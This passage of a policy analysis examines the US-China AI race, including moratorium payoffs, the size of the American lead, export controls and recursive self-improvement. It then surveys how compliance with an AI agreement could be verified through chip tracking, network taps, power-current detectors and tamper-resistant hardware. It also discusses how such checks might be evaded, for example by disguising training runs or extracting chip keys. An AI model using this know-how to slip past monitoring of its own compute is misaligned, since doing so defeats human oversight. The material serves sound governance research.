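Trump, who calls the companies' warnings a hoax, would presumably put the probability of catastrophe near zero. With these payoffs, breaking an agreement would then raise America's from 0.5 to 1. A successor who thought the risk was 15 percent and C was 3 would lose by breaking it. Beijing would have to judge the intentions of later presidents as well as those of the one who signed.

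Domestic politics can also give a leader different interests from the country's. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president's party has to think about the next election, which may come long before a pause brings any benefit. The harm to investors and companies would come sooner. A president might therefore break an agreement that serves the country, or keep a bad one because it is popular.

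The international models also treat each country as a single player that directs its companies, an assumption Abraham and colleagues make explicitly. But several American companies are racing one another as well as China, and Armstrong and colleagues' results for five teams may describe them better than those for two. An agreement between governments would do little if the companies kept racing under it. Fear of catastrophe has not stopped them so far. According to the blog post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, and both run companies that build frontier AI. They may value winning more than they fear catastrophe, but they would also behave this way if they were in a stag hunt and didn't trust their rivals, or if they thought their own AI was safer.

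### What governments think a catastrophe would cost

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium easier to keep. In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the government. A month later, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and in May 2024 a group of governments agreed to link such institutes in a network. The public is also worried. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity, and the blog post cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

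This evidence shows that governments have paid attention to the danger, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. A country can sign a declaration or test its models without losing its lead, so these steps would make sense whether it thought C was 1 or 5. The newest government action Roussel and colleagues cite is from May 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organized the call to ban superintelligence.

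Cases where caution could lose a government a race are more informative, and Emery-Xu and colleagues describe one. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to delay. The scientists calculated that ignition was very unlikely, and the United States went ahead with the test, though Teller and others remained worried until it was over. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A government may therefore keep racing for reasons that none of these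 payoffs include.

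## Whether a lead makes the world safer

Supporters of an American lead in AI expect a country that is well ahead to take more care, despite the example of the Manhattan Project. Extending the lead over China would "buy more time to manage risks" and give Washington more leverage in negotiations, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A lead helps only if it is long enough to matter, the United States can keep it, and its companies and officials use the time for safety. How much of that time they can use also depends on whether coming first would be decisive.

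### How long the lead is

On most measures, the best Chinese models are three to seven months behind the best American models that the public can use.

Researchers usually measure the lead by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to count how many days earlier a closed model had reached each open model's score. The research group Epoch AI lists its own similar comparisons, for general ability and cybersecurity, in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from Britain's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones. In *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh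 (2026) relays a report by The Information on what researchers at DeepSeek told one another in October.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Overall score, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
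| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek researchers, in Parekh | Their own estimate, October 2026 | 3 to 6 months |

Raschka's figure depends heavily on the date, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matches a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached on September 1. It was 52 days behind when Moonshot put it online on October 23, 64 days behind when the weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3.

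Timing also explains part of the difference between Raschka's three months and Epoch AI's six to seven. Epoch AI published its cybersecurity figure a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and based it on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The rest of the difference may be real, since AISI also found a fairly wide gap in cybersecurity. But AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so Chinese models seem to be catching up there too.

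The true gap may be larger than the headline figures, because open models look about four months closer to the frontier on public benchmark questions than on private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 seems to describe a much smaller lead. According to *US vs China*, a website that collects such figures, the index puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. The figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Both models can answer most everyday questions well, so the votes are probably a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks. A model can also trail by only a few points and still be weeks behind. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis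 index, compared with the leader's 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), but by Raschka's method it was already 52 days behind.

None of these measures includes companies' unreleased models. Amodei, who can see at least Anthropic's, writes that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. Anthropic says they have begun to keep their best models proprietary. If so, comparisons based on open weights will increasingly understate what China can do.

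### Why China is further behind in chips than in models

The gap in computing power is far wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were there. They concluded that the data center had the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 percent of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

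Comparing two sites could understate China's computing power if its chips are spread across more places. China has other large sites, and Cottier and Bye think two of them probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. But national figures show a similar gap. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with about three quarters of the performance of an H100. Together they are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of more than a million. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

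These figures leave out the American chips that Chinese companies use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power that China rents abroad at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, or about twelve Horingers. Parekh reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips by renting abroad, and used them to train Kimi K3, which Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on. Other companies bought smuggled chips until an American crackdown about a year ago made renting more popular.

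Following also takes less computing power than leading, because the leader runs the experiments that fail. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) traces several ways knowledge gets out. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model that reasoned at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

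Distillation helps a follower even more directly. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. How much distillation has contributed to these companies' progress is disputed. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation, which suggests that Moonshot doesn't depend on copying. This is weak evidence, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), which Moonshot had built before those defenses were strengthened.

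More chips also let a country run more copies of a model, for more users and on more problems. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that this was America's real advantage, and that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year. Chinese models did not quite catch up, but even when two countries have models of similar quality, one can get ten times as much work out of its models as the other.

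### Whether export controls make the lead longer

Export controls have clearly limited how many good chips China can make. Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits, and according to Anthropic, they cannot yet mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Somala and Bye expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030 but think the controls will probably keep the company from catching up with Nvidia.

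It is harder to show that the controls have widened the gap between models. Washington began restricting advanced chips in 2022. Epoch AI estimated that open models were about three months behind in October 2025 and put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026. Raschka's figure for December is three months. The indexes differ, so small changes mean little, but these figures don't suggest a steadily growing lead. They look more like the forecast in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028 for lack of computing power.

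Supporters of the controls answer that China might have caught up or pulled ahead without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but people in the Chinese industry lend the claim some support. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Some of the gap in computing power would exist even without the controls, however, because Chinese companies are also short of money. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

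The controls also had a major gap until November 2026, because Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips in any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule separately requires a license for chips sent to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, but that requirement has an exception for customers based in the United States.

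The Commerce Department normally writes its own export rules, but its export control bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one (BIS, 2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they had never seen this happen before. Bessent's Treasury, which wants to cut China off, seems to have prevailed over Lutnick's Commerce Department on this rule.

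The rule affected Chinese companies immediately. Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh, and data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until about mid-February to obtain licenses. Three weeks before the rule, ServerNews had reported a forecast that China's rented computing power would almost triple by the end of 2027. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap in models could widen to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. Their estimate predates the rule, so it does not include the loss of rented chips. A nine-month gap would be a real gain for Washington, but less than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Models take months to train, so the first clear evidence of the rule's effect will come during 2027.

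Huawei is the best argument that the controls have a downside. Parekh, citing a New York Times report, writes that Trump tried to cripple the company in his first term and that it is now central to China's AI industry. In September it presented a faster schedule for its next chips. Nvidia halted all sales to China on November 17, which leaves more of the market to Huawei. Beijing also helped create this protected market, since it had already been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. Arbel and Tokson see a similar effect in software, where Chinese laboratories have had to learn to do more with fewer resources, and many customers want cheap, efficient models.

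Export controls can speed up China's chip industry and still leave it further behind, if Nvidia grows faster. The projection that Huawei's output will fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027 fits this pattern. For the next few years, the controls probably hinder China more than they help it. In the longer run they may lose their effect, because China will no longer depend on what Washington allows it to buy if it can make enough good chips itself.

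### Whether the leader would use the time for safety

The case for a lead is weakest where it assumes that the leading company will give up time for safety. The best example of a company doing so is Anthropic, which put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what people intend. He calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off frontier work, many of them to alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

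Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay to Anthropic's training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, even though six weeks is almost half of the lead that Raschka found. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and most of what they learn will go into the model when training starts. Lifland suspects that the true figure is slightly higher.

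The estimate of two or three days is evidence against the idea that pausing one training run gives the world much more time to prepare. But Anthropic could still use the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, which could protect both the public and the American lead, however soon the next model arrives.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would gain more time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it with the same group's model. In that model, superintelligence arrived 37 days later if each new AI system had to wait 14 days before helping with research, and 126 days later if the wait was 60 days. The 126-day delay is more than the 93 days in Raschka's comparison, so a 60-day rule could use up the whole lead if China did not slow down and a lack of chips did not hold it back later. The delay would still be only about a sixth to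 a third of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

Companies can slow down without waiting for a law, and investors may be more tolerant of this than executives fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. One rise in a share price is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the claim that investors punish all caution.

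American companies were less restrained during a lull in major Chinese releases. For more than two months after Kimi K3 came out in July, Chinese companies released no new flagship model that attracted much attention. If pressure from China were the main reason for American companies' haste, they could have slowed down then. Instead, as 佘 points out, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released major models in September and October while calling for frontier development to slow. They were competing with one another, and a lead over China does not relieve that pressure.

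The US government has given little reason to slow down. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who holds this view will use a longer lead to move further ahead.

Anthropic says that a growing number of researchers in China's labs and policy circles worry about AI safety, but that the labs' safety practices still fall short of American ones. It cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

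Chinese companies also often release the weights of capable models, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

American companies still have the better record on misuse, which is a fair reason to prefer that they stay ahead. But a longer lead would not necessarily make them more careful than they are now.

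### Whether coming first would be decisive

Arbel and Tokson think the idea of winning the AI race is mistaken. The Moon landing ended the space race, but AI has no such endpoint, because other countries will soon match any level of ability the leader reaches. They argue that the leader could make its advantage last only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Even then, the leader would have to deal with China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks that an AI could attack.

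They also doubt that a lead in models brings lasting economic power, because users switch between models according to price and convenience, and companies change places on the leaderboards every month. By contrast, the West has kept its lead in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips for decades, because these depend on factories, enormous investment and skills that nobody can learn from a paper. By that reasoning, America's lead in chips, which it and its allies control together, is more durable than its lead in models, which are easier to copy.

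Anthropic writes that calling the competition a race gives a "false impression that there is a finish line", but it also expects an advantage in computing power to compound. AI would then speed up work on chips, biotechnology and materials, extending the lead to those fields.

Recursive self-improvement is the strongest reason to think that a short lead could become decisive. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its models can first do most AI research, and its progress then speeds up tenfold. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old speed. The follower now speeds up too, but if it has a tenth of the chips, it can run far fewer AI researchers and will probably fall further behind. For a while, the leader might be able to do things its rival can't defend against.

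Arbel and Tokson accept that this is the best case for a durable lead but give reasons to doubt it. Returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and each further improvement in language models has taken a much larger increase in computing power. Faster research would soon run into shortages of hardware and electricity, and China is very good at building power stations. If progress slows again after a burst, the follower catches up. Thieves could also close the gap in an afternoon by copying the leader's model.

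Nobody has yet seen AI improve itself without people, so the evidence can't settle whether a lead would be decisive. With today's AI, a lead of a few months is clearly not decisive, since China has trailed by about that much for years and remains a great power with competitive models. Whether the same would be true after a burst of self-improvement depends on how long the burst lasts and how many chips each side has when it starts.

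Even a huge lead in ability would give the leader little time to be careful. In the example, the leader is two and a half years ahead by the old measure, but if it stops work to check whether its models are safe, a follower moving as fast as the leader had been would catch up in only three months. A shortage of chips would lengthen that period by an unknown amount. The more decisive the leader thinks victory will be, the less willing it will be to stop. If it thinks victory will settle little, it can take time to be careful, but it also has less reason to fear that China will get there first.

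## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

A government that gives up a lead, or a chance to catch up, needs to know whether its rival is complying. Dodge and Hochberg think checking is close to impossible, while Plan A assumes that auditors can account for roughly 98.5 percent of existing chips. The difficulty depends on what the agreement limits. Inspectors could already count the chips in a known building, but showing a foreign government what those chips have computed, without giving away secrets, is much harder.

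### What inspectors would have to find out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared models came from the training it describes, and that those models have the properties the agreement requires. They also have to confirm that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden other data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

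In practice, inspectors would be checking some or all of these:

- Chip stocks: how many advanced chips exist, who owns them and where they are.
- Data centers: which sites hold enough chips to matter.
- Training runs: how much computation each run uses, and what the model is for.
- Test results: whether the model that passed the tests is the one in use, and whether the tests were any good.
- Deployment: which models are running, including unreleased ones that a company uses for its own research.

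Even perfect checking shows only that a country obeyed a rule, such as a cap on training. Baker and colleagues point out that a separate analysis is needed to show that the rule makes anyone safer.

### How large a forbidden training run would be

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip like Nvidia's H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, well below its theoretical maximum because chips spend time waiting for data. In 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), one chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so reaching the limit in that time takes about 32,000 chips. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run needs about 45 megawatts (MW).

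| Size of run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW |

The Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, could finish the 10²⁶ run in about 36 days. Spread over a full year, the same run would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 MW.

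If a new chip does twice as much useful work for the same power, the run needs half as many chips and half as much electricity. Better algorithms let a smaller run produce an equally capable model, although a run of 10²⁶ FLOP still takes as many chips as before. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then in two years developers could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take about 3,600 of today's chips and 5 MW, or 2.5 MW with chips twice as efficient. Keeping the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore allow more capable models every year, while lowering it would require inspectors to find smaller and smaller sites.

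### Watching from outside

Governments already watch one another through "national technical means", which are satellites, intercepted signals and other methods that need no permission. To find a data center, analysts collect building permits and company documents, then look at satellite images for cooling equipment, which best distinguishes a data center from other large buildings. They can also use the cooling to estimate how many chips are inside, as Epoch AI did for Horinger.

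According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. With the chips in the example, 10 MW is enough for a 90-day run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Satellites would probably reveal the site of a 90-day run at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, but they could miss one at 10²⁵ and would be even less reliable at the draft treaty's 10²⁴.

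Koopmanschap and Barten also use counts by Epoch AI to show how much outsiders can learn from public sources. Epoch AI has located the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities, and an intelligence agency could do better. But the 32,000 chips in the example are less than 1 percent of the chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a company.

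Satellites also cannot show what a data center is used for. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, that watching from outside is of limited use for checking computation. Checking it requires help from the country under inspection.

### Counting the chips

To set up a chip registry, each country would declare its chips and where they are. Inspectors would visit the data centers to count them, and cameras would then show whether any were removed. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory through testing, packaging and installation.

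In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, because so few companies can make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used in chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten add that governments could halt production if tracking failed. China's own chip industry makes tracking harder, because inspectors would also need access to the factories that supply Huawei.

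*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it requires many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A stricter regime would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. The paper cites an assessment by the policy researcher Miles Brundage and others that this level of checking is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

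A registry is least reliable for chips sold before it began, because tracking new chips does not reveal old ones that a country left out of its declaration. If auditors found 98.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, the roughly 300,000 they missed could together complete a run of almost 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at the speed in the example. Those chips would probably be scattered among many owners and countries, so no single government could use them all.

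### Checking what the chips do

McBride and Thierer think inspectors would need deep access to a company's model, data and code. Most of the methods under development are meant to avoid such access. The company keeps its data, and the inspectors keep evidence that would reveal any later change to the data.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how this could work with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable:

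1. The taps cover every cable between the data center and the outside world. They turn each piece of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that would not match if anyone altered the data.
2. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints. The operator stores the data itself.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure computing facility.
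4. The facility repeats the declared computation and compares the result with the record. The inspectors learn whether the two match but do not see the data.

The inspectors can repeat a random sample of the recorded computations. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, inspectors making 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however large the data center. They would need 32,000 checks for the same chance if only 0.01 percent were false. The formula assumes that repeating a computation always exposes a false record, which is hard to guarantee because AI chips do not always give exactly the same output twice.

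Taps at the boundary of a data center make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out, as long as guards make sure there is no other connection. They do not prevent the computation itself, but taps between the chips could detect it.

Inspectors can check training in a similar way. The operator records the code, the data and copies of the model at intervals, and the inspectors pick an interval and rerun it. They then add up the chip-hours the declared work needed and compare the total with the chip-hours available. If few are left over, the chips could not also have done a large forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted computing facility that this requires "a tall order".

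As a less demanding first step, companies could regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Lifland (2026) proposes this in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* and argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs it, even a waiting period like Amodei's, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise says that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

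Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think that a basic version of these audits would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That is accurate enough for some rules but much too loose for others. In one of their examples, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on making models more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent, which an auditor could easily detect despite a 6 percent error. But if 6 percent of the work on a million H100s went unexplained, that would equal the work of 60,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

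Power use gives inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to record 23.4 hours of the current that an AI chip drew while it idled, trained models or ran finished ones. Kimpson built a detector that learned only the patterns of idling and running finished models, and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recorded stretches of training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

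It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 32,000 chips would produce about one false alarm every second. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, and inspectors could require several chips to look suspicious at once, but a data center would still need a better filter. The detector also needs a trustworthy recording of permitted work, because if that recording is wrong, it can miss training without any sign of trouble. Scher and Thiergart had doubted that power readings could distinguish kinds of work if a government was trying to deceive inspectors. Kimpson's result is a reason to be more hopeful, though a government could put far more effort into deception than one researcher could.

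Kimpson's detector treats all training as forbidden, so it suits a moratorium better than a cap. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes two options for negotiators. They could check that chips are used only for inference (running finished models), which would support a pause in training, or they could check training itself, which is harder but lets some of it continue. Lui warns against putting most of the effort into inference-only checks, since governments might want an agreement that permits limited training.

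A cheaper way to limit chips to inference is to slow the connections between groups of them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones. The slow connections can carry text answers but not the huge amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had changed the wiring, but they would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think minor modifications to existing technology would probably be enough.

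Cryptography can show which model is running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to one model and then prove that a response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the original computation. Proving every answer would therefore be impractical, but proving a random one in a thousand would add only 7 to 10 percent to the total computation. These proofs cover only the answers a company declares and cannot reveal what else the chips did.

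### Chips that report on themselves

Baker and colleagues explain how AI chips could also log their own activity for confidential analysis, using features similar to the security features many chips already have. Those existing features let a chip start only with approved software and keep data private while processing it. A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. Both methods depend on a secret digital key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could forge the results.

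Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, go further by adding a separate processor that oversees the AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared work. It could also control which other chips the AI chip connects to and block forbidden computations. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

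Washington and Beijing would each worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest three remedies in *Part III* of their series on flexHEGs. Experts from both countries could examine an existing design, or the countries could create a new one together and justify every choice. Failing that, each country could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

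Inspectors would still need to check the factories. If they took apart a random one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, and an over 99 percent chance if there were 5,000. A forbidden run at 10²⁶ FLOP needs tens of thousands of chips, so random testing could probably expose tampering on that scale if close examination could reveal it. Testing would be much less effective against a flaw in the shared design, which would affect every device.

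### Testing the models

An agreement might allow a model only if it passes certain tests. Inspectors would then need to confirm that they are testing the right model. They could do this by running it inside a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this soon but doubt that today's chips could keep out a well-resourced government.

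The tests themselves are a bigger problem, because even a perfectly secure test does little good if it misses a dangerous ability. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's catalogue says that measuring what frontier models can do is still difficult, though a slowdown might leave time to improve the tests.

To check whether companies follow rules about how they use a model after testing, inspectors need to know about every copy. One approach is to keep the model's weights in the data center and monitor that building closely. This could work for a secret or proprietary model, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

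### Finding what nobody declared

Taps and power meters are useful only in buildings that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement would first break down in the search for the other buildings. Inspectors can cut the power to any data center under control, however small, if they cannot tell what it is doing. They can also track new chips one at a time. But as smaller runs become dangerous, inspectors have to search for hidden chips in more buildings, and in ones that look more ordinary.

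Distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, makes the search even harder. Harack and colleagues assume that it will become almost as efficient as training at one site, so an agreement would have to cover small data centers too. Verification could also miss research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored chips for forbidden methods. People could still discover better algorithms on a small secret cluster, but these reviews would stop them from using those algorithms in the largest known data centers.

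People can reveal things that instruments miss. Three of the six layers of checking that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and spying. Inspectors might interview engineers separately and look for contradictions, or offer a confidential way to report a secret project. These methods need no new technology, and two governments could start using them quickly.

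Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. With 100 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 63 percent, and with 500 it is over 99 percent. A government would choose loyal people and threaten to punish anyone who talked, so the real chances could be far lower. Whistleblowers may also face greater risk in China than in the United States, in which case whistleblowing would expose American cheating more easily than Chinese cheating.

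### How soon the methods could be ready

Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 what governments could verify immediately and what they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Kind of agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources toward a common goal | Yes | Yes |
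| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Limit what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the dispute is about limits on what data centers compute. Harack and colleagues think governments could check such limits "within a few years" if they installed simple monitoring hardware and built a data center that both sides could verify. They think so even though they assume that algorithms improve fast and that armed forces use AI for secret work.

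Baker and colleagues think states could become confident in their checks on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of chips over several months. They interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. They propose six layers of checks, each of which could verify an agreement alone if complete, so a failure in one need not undermine the others. But they warn that without substantial further research, people could probably get around the three technical layers: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters.

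Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods in their catalogue need years of development. They are still fairly optimistic about an agreement in the near future because countries can grant inspectors access where the technology isn't ready. For example, if no device can prove what a data center is doing, a country can let inspectors inside.

The broad agreement among these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share some authors. Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and Baker and colleagues', and Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and the catalogue. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, bring in Chinese researchers and Jeffrey Ding, the critic of Anthropic's views on China. Their paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.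 Judging by the names, the first seems to involve inspections and interviews, the second cryptographic proofs, and the third monitoring equipment. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing and talks with governments and industry. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by China's Tsinghua University, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did.

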